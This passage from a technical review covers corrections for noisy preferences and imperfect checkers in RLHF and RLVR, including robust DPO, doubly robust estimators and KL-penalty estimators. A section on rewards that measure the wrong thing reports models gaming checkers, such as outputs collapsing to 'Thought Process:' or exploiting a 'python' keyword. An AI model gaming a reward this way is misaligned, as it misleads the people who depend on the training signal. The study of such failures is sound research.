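The best evidence for the weighting itself comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units, where the weights needed no flattening. Ordinary training improved the true reward at first and then reduced it, while the reweighted version came close to the best policy in three rounds. This matches the theory, which describes a reward model too small to be right everywhere and weights that stay manageable. With a large reward model, the weights may also lose their effect because the model can fit every comparison, as Byrd and Lipton found with image classifiers.

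### Adapting a reward model without weights

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that generates new comparisons instead of reweighting old ones. It samples ten responses per prompt from the current policy and groups those with the same meaning. It then labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. On summaries, this did worse than ordinary RLHF, with win rates of 57.1% for Pythia 1B and 72.8% for Qwen2.5. The labels reward the model for giving its most common answer, which is only useful if that answer is usually the best one.

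Another approach changes how the reward model represents text. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) start with labelled comparisons from one domain and unlabelled responses from another. A second network learns to distinguish the domains using the reward model's internal representations, and the reward model learns to make that difficult while still predicting the labelled preferences. The second network estimates the *Wasserstein distance* between the two domains' representations, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

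Unlike importance weights, this distance is still meaningful when the training and target data don't overlap. Reweighting English comparisons can't turn them into Korean ones, but their representations can still match. The method raised average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations from 62.1% to 66.1% when the training preferences were in English. With only ten labelled safety comparisons, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

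Matching the two domains' representations doesn't guarantee that good responses in one are matched with good responses in the other. When the reward model was trained on short arguments and tested on long essays, its rank correlation with human scores was 0.556, compared with 0.562 for a simpler method and 0.855 for training on labelled essays. Wu and Choudhury tested fixed domains, but in RLHF the language model keeps changing in response to the reward model.

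### An unbiased loss for flipped preferences

Annotators also make mistakes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded preference has a known probability e < ½ of being the reverse of the true one. They apply the correction to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO calculates a margin m, a constant times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the recorded winner relative to the recorded loser. The loss is ℓ(m) = ln(1 + exp(−m)), and swapping the winner and loser changes it to ℓ(−m).

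To undo the flips, look for a combination a·ℓ(stated) + b·ℓ(reversed) whose average is the loss on the true preference. The stated preference is true with probability 1 − e, so the coefficients must satisfy

(1 − e)·a + e·b = 1 and e·a + (1 − e)·b = 0.

The solution is a = (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) and b = −e/(1 − 2e), which gives the *robust DPO* loss

[(1 − e)·ℓ(m) − e·ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2e).

Averaged over the possible flips, this equals ℓ for the true preference for any model that doesn't depend on which labels were flipped.

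Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the formula simplifies to

ℓ(m) − m·e/(1 − 2e).

The first part approaches zero as the margin grows, and the second falls without limit. A model can therefore keep lowering the loss by increasing its margin on every stated preference, including the mislabelled ones. This is the same kind of failure as negative empirical risk in positive-unlabelled learning. If 40% of the labels are wrong and a flexible model gives every stated preference a margin of 10, the estimated loss is −20, but the model's average loss on the true preferences is 4.

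Asking several annotators about the same pair helps, because the model can give that pair only one margin. But the loss still has no minimum if the fraction of annotators who agree exceeds 1 − e, where e is the flip rate. With a flip rate of 10% and ten annotators who share the same true preference, this requires all ten to agree, which happens 35% of the time.

### Why label smoothing stops

*Label smoothing* adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other:

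(1 − e)·ℓ(m) + e·ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + e·m.

Eric Mitchell proposed this version of DPO in 2023. The slope of its loss is zero when σ(−m) = e, so the loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin, m = log((1 − e)/e). This margin is 2.2 for a flip rate e of 10% and 0.41 for 40%. The table compares the losses on a stated preference at a flip rate of 10%.

| Margin | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Label smoothing |
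|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −1.25 | 1.00 |

The smoothed loss is biased for a fixed model, but it exactly equals the true loss of a model that has memorised the labels. If such a model gives every stated preference the margin m, a share 1 − e of those preferences are true and the rest are reversed, so its average loss on the true preferences is (1 − e)·ℓ(m) + e·ℓ(−m). The last column of the table therefore shows the memorising model's true loss, which rises once the margin passes 2.2, while the unbiased estimate keeps falling.

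Chowdhury and colleagues compare how strongly each loss pushes the two responses apart. Ordinary DPO has a weight of σ(−m), which shrinks toward zero as the margin m grows. The robust loss adds e/(1 − 2e) to this weight, so it keeps pushing the responses apart however large the margin gets. Smoothing subtracts e, so the weight eventually turns negative and the loss pushes the responses back together. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the robust loss moves faster in the wrong direction on mislabelled pairs, but also faster in the right direction on correctly labelled pairs, which are more common.

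Their guarantee assumes that the parameters and margins are bounded, which rules out the collapse. For a model whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, the error bound is proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of comparisons, and e the fraction of labels that are wrong. Guaranteeing the same accuracy as with clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data, or 25 times as much when 40% of labels are wrong. For neural networks, the bound has an additional term that doesn't vanish with more data.

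### Results with noisy preferences

The first experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of film reviews. Chowdhury and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, discarded near-ties and flipped 40% of the preferences. The table gives the final model's average reward, where values closer to 1 are better.

| Training method | Clean labels | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Robust loss |
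|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The robust loss did best both times, and under DPO it matched training on clean labels. Training was short, which helps explain why it didn't collapse. A thousand steps with batches of 16 are only 1.6 passes over the 10,000 training pairs, so the model had little chance to memorise individual labels.

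For a model that doesn't memorise, label smoothing makes the noise worse. Flipping 40% of the labels reduces the best margin for ordinary DPO to log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Smoothing mixes the labels a second time, so the true winner gets only 52% of the weight and the best margin falls to 0.08. The loss then does little to move the model from its starting point. This fits the DPO results, but it doesn't explain why smoothing beat the ordinary loss when the comparisons were used to train a separate reward model.

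The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful or the more harmless of two responses to the same prompt. The dataset's flip rate is unknown, and of the four assumed values tried, 10% worked best. The win rate was how often a language model judged the trained model's responses better than the preferred responses in the data. Compared with the starting model, the win rate of Llama-2-7B improved by 51.2% with the robust loss, 45.8% with ordinary DPO and 39.2% with smoothing. For GPT-2 Large, the figures were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The robust loss's advantage over ordinary DPO is modest. The unlimited term is also weak at an assumed flip rate of 10%, where its slope is only 0.125, compared with 2 at 40%. None of these experiments trained a flexible model for long enough to show whether the robust loss eventually fails.

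### Doubly robust preference methods

DPO also depends on the reference policy, the model assumed to have written the responses. If another model wrote them, its probabilities may be unknown. Doubly robust estimation can protect against an error in either these probabilities or a model of the annotators' preferences. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) applied this idea to language-model objectives, and *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) developed a version for pairwise comparisons.

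Their target is the probability that an annotator prefers the new policy's response to the reference policy's. Let ĝ(y, y′) be a model's estimate of the probability that y beats y′. For responses y₁ and y₂ with importance weights w₁ and w₂, and with Z equal to 1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise, each comparison contributes

½·[ĝ(π, y₁) + ĝ(π, y₂)] + ½·(w₁ − w₂)·(Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)),

where ĝ(π, y) is the average prediction for the new policy's responses against y. The second part corrects the model's errors.

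Suppose the reference policy writes responses A and B equally often, annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, and the new policy always writes A. The new policy ties half of its comparisons with the reference policy and wins 80% of the rest, so its true win rate is 0.65, counting ties as half a win. A preference model that gives A a 60% chance of beating B yields an estimate of 0.55. The correction adds the missing 0.10 if the reference probabilities are right. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the reference policy writes A 60% of the time, the correction adds 0.083 and the estimate is 0.633. The errors in the preference model and the reference probabilities multiply, as the corresponding errors do in learning from logged decisions.

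Xu and colleagues checked this on film reviews with a true value of 0.681, over 500 simulations. The estimate hardly improved after 800 comparisons when both components were wrong, but the error became much smaller when either one was right. They then trained language models on the estimate. On summaries, where the available reference model was known to be imperfect, a separate language model preferred their method's output to robust DPO's in 65.0% of comparisons and to label-smoothed DPO's in 63.5%. On dialogue prompts from outside the training data, their method performed about as well as both.

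The training algorithm clips the importance weights, so the correction is incomplete when the preference model is wrong. The theory also assumes bounded weights and a policy class of limited complexity. Even if ĝ is exactly right, a flexible policy could still raise the estimate by copying the stated winner whenever Z − ĝ is positive. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed the same problem in doubly robust learning from logged decisions.

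### Correcting an automatic checker

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program compares the model's answer with a reference or runs its code, and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The program can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative), perhaps because the answer is written as 12/36 and the reference as 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections.

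The *backward correction* replaces the observed reward r with

(r − FP)/(1 − FP − FN),

where FP and FN are the false-positive and false-negative rates. With FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.4, an observed 1 becomes 0.8/0.4 = 2 and an observed 0 becomes −0.2/0.4 = −0.5. The checker accepts 60% of correct answers, so their average corrected reward is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 1. It accepts 20% of wrong answers, whose average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0. Both averages are what an error-free checker would give.

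The distance between the two corrected rewards is 1/(1 − FP − FN). It is 2.5 here, 10 if the error rates add up to 0.9, and 100 if they add up to 0.99. At a sum of 1, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information and the correction divides by zero. Close to that point, a small mistake in the estimated error rates greatly changes the size of the reward or reverses its sign.

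Real checkers are usually better than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Cai and colleagues measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 problems. A language model used as the checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, which gives corrected rewards of 1.32 for accepted answers and −0.67 for rejected ones.

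### Whether group normalisation cancels the correction

The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards. As long as the error rates add up to less than 1, GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the average reward for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation, so correcting the rewards before this step doesn't change the advantages. For example, if the checker accepts three of eight responses, the advantages are 1.29 for accepted responses and −0.77 for rejected ones, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or the corrected values of 2 and −0.5.

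Without the division by the standard deviation, only the shift cancels. The factor of 2.5 remains, but it is the same for every prompt, so it works like a higher learning rate or a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi similarly find that subtracting the group average removes the false-positive rate (FP) and leaves the clean signal multiplied by 1 − FP − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate. Random errors therefore shrink the update without changing its average direction.

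Dividing by the standard deviation adds a distortion that depends on the prompt. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that checker errors change the standard deviation as well as the average. With the same error rates, the normalised signal is 41% of its error-free strength for a prompt that the model solves half the time, but only 21% for one it solves 5% of the time. The correction can restore the balance between prompts if the algorithm divides by an estimate of the *true* standard deviation instead. In the group of eight, the estimated success rate is (0.375 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.44, and the advantages become 3.15 and −1.89. The estimate is unreliable in small groups. If the checker accepts only one response of eight, the estimated success rate is −0.19, which is impossible.

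Cai and colleagues' *forward correction* reweights the gradient terms so that their average points in the same direction as the clean gradient, and it needs only the false-negative rate (FN). One possible choice of weights is FN for an accepted response and FN − 1 for a rejected one, or 0.4 and −0.6 in the example. Correct responses then have an average weight of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, and wrong ones have 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.4. On average, training pushes down wrong responses and leaves correct ones alone. The two weights always differ by exactly 1, so they can't become arbitrarily large.

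But these weights equal the observed reward minus 0.6, so subtracting the group average cancels this correction too. Any benefit over ordinary GRPO must come from applying a correction after the normalisation or from changing the normalisation. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training in mathematics, and that the forward correction learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

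### Does correcting random errors help?

If random errors only shrink the update, longer training should make up for them. In the model that Rad, Filom and colleagues analyse in *Rate or Fate?*, learning slows as the sum of the error rates approaches 1 and reverses when the sum exceeds 1. Some experiments fit this well. In one cited by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%.

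Other results fit less well. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added errors to the rewards of two small Qwen models on school mathematics and found that a gap in accuracy persisted even with far more responses per prompt. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the accuracy at which GRPO settles when there is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. By their formula, with a penalty strength of 0.5 and the error rates used above, a prompt with an initial success rate of 20% settles at about 56%, compared with almost 100% without noise. At a strength of 0.05, the drop almost disappears.

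Their own correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in code with real reward models and estimated error rates. However, they trained without PPO's ratio clipping, and Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it, without any correction, raised the accuracy of a model trained on noisy rewards by about six points. Part of the correction's benefit may therefore come from compensating for an unusually fragile training setup.

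### Error rates that vary

A single pair of error rates often describes a checker poorly. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) tested a checker that requires an exact match with the reference answer. For Qwen3-8B, it rejected 64.2% of correct answers in Japanese, 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese, and it accepted no wrong ones. The pattern also depended on the model. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, English had the highest rate of false rejections, at about 34%.

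Correcting Qwen3-8B's rewards with the average false-negative rate of 27.9% would multiply every accepted answer's reward by 1.39. Correct answers would then earn 0.50 on average in Japanese, 1.22 in English and 1.29 in Chinese, instead of 1 in all three.

Separate rates for each language would fix these averages but not the error itself, which depends on how the model writes its answer. Of the 308 correct Japanese answers that the checker rejected, 307 had angle brackets around the number. Within a group of Japanese responses, the checker favours those without brackets, and a correction that treats errors as random can't remove that bias. Comparing the numbers instead of the text would have recovered about 95% of the rejected answers.

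Error rates also change with problem difficulty and over time. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. It caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model that wrote them became stronger. Cai and colleagues address part of this by having a small language model recheck rejected answers during training, which keeps the estimated false-negative rate up to date.

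### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

The most damaging errors are those that a policy can learn to trigger. Suppose a certain phrase always gets a wrong answer accepted, while the checker's overall error rates are still 20% and 40%. Under the backward correction, a wrong answer containing the phrase earns 2 every time, while a correct answer earns 1 on average. The correction therefore raises the advantage of cheating from 0.4 to 1. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training with a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced the model's true accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the language model judging them accepted that opening. Neither of Cai and colleagues' corrections has been tested against such errors.

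None of the methods in this section can repair a reward that measures the wrong thing. Reweighting a reward model makes it better at predicting what annotators would choose among the current policy's responses. Robust DPO recovers the choices they would have made without random slips, and the checker corrections recover the verdicts of a checker without random errors. If annotators consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, there are no random errors to correct, and an unbiased method will train the model to give confident wrong answers. A perfectly accurate check of the final answer still rewards a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that even the proof checker Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author intended.

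## Estimating the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point

Most RLHF developers subtract a penalty from the reward to limit how far a language model can exploit the reward's errors. The penalty grows as the model moves away from a fixed *reference model*, usually its own starting point. It limits the total change, whereas *PPO clipping* limits only the change within each batch. Over-optimising a reward model can leave a language model writing nonsense, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this penalty as the most popular protection against it.

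Developers estimate the penalty from text the model writes. The usual estimates are unbiased for any fixed model, but training on them may apply the wrong penalty or none at all.

### Three estimates of one divergence

The penalty is a strength β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If p(y) is the model's probability of a token y and p_ref(y) is the reference model's, the divergence is

KL(p, p_ref) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/p_ref(y)).

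The penalty is zero when the model being trained and the starting model agree, and positive otherwise. Calculating it exactly for a whole response would require summing over every possible sequence of tokens, and there are far too many. Developers instead score each token the model wrote and add up the scores.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways to score a token. With r = p_ref(y)/p(y), they are

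k1 = −log r, k2 = ½·(log r)², and k3 = r − 1 − log r.

Of the three estimators, k1 and k3 are unbiased and k2 is biased. The average of k1 is the divergence by definition. The estimator k3 adds r − 1 to k1, and this term averages zero because Σ p·(p_ref/p) = Σ p_ref = 1. k3 is also never negative, since log r is at most r − 1.

Schulman tested the estimators k1, k2 and k3 on two bell curves of equal width. When the centres were 0.1 apart, the standard deviation was 20 times the true divergence for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was 0.2%. When the centres were 1 apart, the standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true divergence, and the bias of k2 was 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2.

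That ranking can change when the model assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the reference model. Suppose there are only two possible tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.001 | 0.999 | | |
| Reference model's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| k1 | −6.2 | 0.69 | 0.685 | 0.22 |
| k2 | 19.3 | 0.24 | 0.259 | 0.60 |
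| k3 | 493 | 0.19 | 0.685 | 15.6 |

Here k3 is about 70 times as noisy as k1. Almost three quarters of k3's average comes from token A, which the model writes once in a thousand times. In 90% of samples of 100 tokens, A does not appear, and k3 then averages 0.19 instead of 0.685.

Another option is to calculate the full sum over the vocabulary at each position instead of using a single sampled token. This removes the noise from the choice of that token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a less noisy estimator based on this kind of averaging, known as Rao–Blackwellisation.

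### Why the gradient can be wrong

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, not just its value. When the parameters change, the average of an estimate k changes for two reasons: each token's score changes, and the model writes each token more or less often. By the product rule,

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k·∇log p].

If a developer adds k to the loss, the software calculates only the first term, because it treats the sampled tokens as fixed data. If the developer subtracts k from the reward instead, training uses only the second term, because a policy gradient multiplies ∇log p by the reward without differentiating the reward.

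For k1, the first term is E[∇log p] = Σ ∇p, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. As a loss, k1 therefore adds noise but, on average, no penalty. The second term must be the whole gradient, so k1 works correctly in the reward.

The gradient of k2 is log(p/p_ref)·∇log p, which is the second term for k1. So k2 gives the right gradient when used as a loss, even though its value is biased.

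The gradient of k3 is (1 − r)·∇log p. The 1 averages away as before, which leaves

−Σ p_ref·∇log p = ∇KL(p_ref, p).

This is the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped. (Papers differ on which direction they call "forward" and which "reverse".) The next table gives the factor that multiplies ∇log p when the model writes token A. Training lowers the penalty, so a negative factor raises the token's probability.

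| Estimate and place | Factor | Value for token A | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | Zero |
| k2 in the loss | log(p/p_ref) | −6.2 | Correct |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − r | −499 | That of the reversed divergence |
| k1 in the reward | log(p/p_ref) | −6.2 | Correct |
| k3 in the reward | r − 1 − log r | 493 | Correct minus reversed |

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the effect of using k3 as a loss is arbitrary. The estimate −log r + λ·(r − 1) is unbiased for any constant λ, but when it is used as a loss, its average gradient is λ times that of the reversed divergence. The whole penalty therefore comes from the λ·(r − 1) term, which Schulman added only to reduce noise.

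Using k3 in the reward, as in the last row of the table, is more dangerous. The reference model gives token A a higher probability than the trained model does, so a penalty should make A more likely. Instead, the trained model's reward falls by 493β whenever it writes A, and it learns to write A even less. The corresponding objective is KL(p, p_ref) − KL(p_ref, p), which is 0.685 − 2.761 = −2.08 in the example. As with the unbiased losses for positive-unlabelled data, the subtracted term lets the objective fall without limit, in this case as the trained model's probability of A approaches zero.

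### What the reversed divergence changes

With the intended penalty, the best policy has probabilities proportional to p_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β), where R is the reward. With the reversed penalty, the probabilities are β·p_ref(y)/(λ − R(y)), where λ is now the number that makes them add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes a right and a wrong answer equally often, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The best policy then writes the wrong answer 0.0045% of the time with the intended penalty, but 4.75% of the time with the reversed one.

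The same β can thus restrain the model much more under the reversed divergence, which rises steeply when the model gives almost no probability to something the reference model would write. In simulations with 100 possible actions, Tang and Munos found that training with k3 as a loss converged to this second policy.

They regard the substitution as a bug. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, which appeared at about the same time, treats the direction of the divergence as a design choice and derives losses for both directions. A developer may have good reasons to prefer the reversed divergence, but many who use k3 write the unreversed one in their objective.

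### What happened in training

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. Using k1 as a loss gave the largest divergence for a given reward, as expected if it applies no penalty. The correct gradient and k3 as a loss gave similar rewards at the same divergence. The two directions are almost equal near the reference model, so this test could not reveal much difference.

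The difference was clear when the models started far apart. In *on-policy distillation*, a smaller model learns to match a larger one by minimising the divergence on its own responses. Tang and Munos distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 as a loss made little progress. This case matters in practice because DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation to combine the specialist models behind its V4 series.

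A gradient that is correct for each token is still incomplete for a whole response, because an early token affects which tokens come later, and the model may differ more from the reference model on some continuations than on others. The full gradient multiplies each token's ∇log p by the sum of k1 over that token and all later ones. A token-level loss leaves out the later tokens' terms. In the distillation test, including them reduced the divergence faster, and subtracting a baseline to reduce noise helped further.

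Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, using fresh samples and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

- With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at three of the four strengths and Qwen at some of them. Stable Qwen runs resembled training with no penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the instability.
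- With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every strength.
- With k3 in the loss or k1 in the reward, training was stable.

Of the two stable choices, putting k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 15.9% higher on mathematics and 3.7% higher on the science subjects.

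Shah and colleagues attribute this to the unbiased gradient, but a weaker restraint could explain part of it. They compared the two at the same β, and lower values of β gave better scores with both. They also found that k3 in the loss kept the reversed divergence lower and the entropy higher, as a stronger restraint on abandoning tokens would. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal divergence and saw little difference.

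Another experiment used k3 in both the reward and the loss. For token A, the factors 493 and −499 then add up to −6.2, the correct value. In a run with β = 0.1, this combination also outperformed k3 in the loss alone. The result confirms that the missing term matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of the restraint's strength either.

The exponential in k3 becomes a bigger problem for whole sequences. If the two models' log-probabilities for a response differ by 20, k2 is 200 but k3 can be about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for this reason and reports that k2 was the most robust of the three estimates on Sudoku puzzles.

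### Old samples and the DeepSeek-V3.2 correction

All these derivations assume that the current model generated the text, but in practice the samples often come from older weights or mismatched software. The average of r is then no longer 1, so k3 becomes biased. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 computed on such tokens does not estimate the divergence in either direction.

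Suppose the older model gave token A a probability of 0.01, ten times what the current model gives it. A would then appear in the data ten times as often as in the current model's own samples, and the average of k3 would rise from 0.685 to 5.1. Each time A appears, the k3 term in the loss pushes its probability up with a weight of 499.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses k3 in this uncorrected form. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the factor 1 − r has no limit when the current model gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does. The resulting updates are noisy, and their accumulated effects lower the quality of the model's text and make training unstable.

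The remedy is to multiply k3 by the importance ratio ρ = p/p_old, where p_old is the older model's probability:

ρ·(r − 1 − log r).

This restores the right average value, because ρ reweights the old samples to the current model. It also repairs the gradient. Since ∇ρ = ρ·∇log p, the product rule gives

ρ·(r − 1 − log r)·∇log p + ρ·(1 − r)·∇log p = ρ·log(p/p_ref)·∇log p.

The large terms cancel, so for token A, where ρ is 0.1, the factor is −0.62 instead of −499. As the model makes a token even less likely, the factor approaches zero instead of growing.

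The correction works only if the software differentiates ρ. If it treats ρ as a constant, the first term disappears and the average gradient is again the gradient of the reversed divergence. This is true even on fresh samples, where ρ equals 1, because its gradient isn't zero.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* calls the corrected gradient unbiased, which is true for each token's own divergence given the text before it. Like PPO's ratio, ρ doesn't correct for that earlier text, and the loss still leaves out the token's effect on later ones. The paper introduces the correction alongside three other stabilising measures, so the model's success doesn't show how much this one contributed.

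Even an imperfect penalty can be useful when samples are outdated. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles with the generator's lag set to 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. A weak penalty (β = 0.005) stabilised it with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although both are biased in this setting. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

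### Whether recent systems keep the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026. Practice varies more when a program checks the answers. DAPO dropped the penalty to let the model explore further and to save memory, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* found that a weak penalty or none could work better in mathematics. Shah and colleagues got their best results without a penalty in a test on predicting code inputs and outputs.

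Other projects handled the penalty in different ways. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the reference model didn't fit in the memory of its two processors. *DeepTool* (2026) gives the formula for k3 but sets its coefficient to zero. *TEMPO* (2026) subtracts k1 from the advantage, after centring it on the batch average, and exempts formatting tokens. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) still puts uncorrected k3, computed on samples from an older policy, in the loss.

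*CatalyticMLLM* (2026) puts k1 in the loss, averaged over the length of each response, and reports that it effectively limits how far the model drifts. The algebra shows that k1 has no such effect on the model's own samples. Dividing by the length leaves only a slight push towards longer responses that doesn't depend on the reference model. Any limit on drift in that system probably comes from something else, such as a low learning rate or short training.

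Removing the penalty can also be harmful. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO models trained from scratch with rare rewards got worse over time without a penalty. The penalty in these experiments measured distance from the policy that had generated the batch, since there was no pretrained model to stay close to. It therefore limited how far each batch could move the policy, much as PPO clipping does, so the result doesn't show whether a model needs to stay near its starting point.
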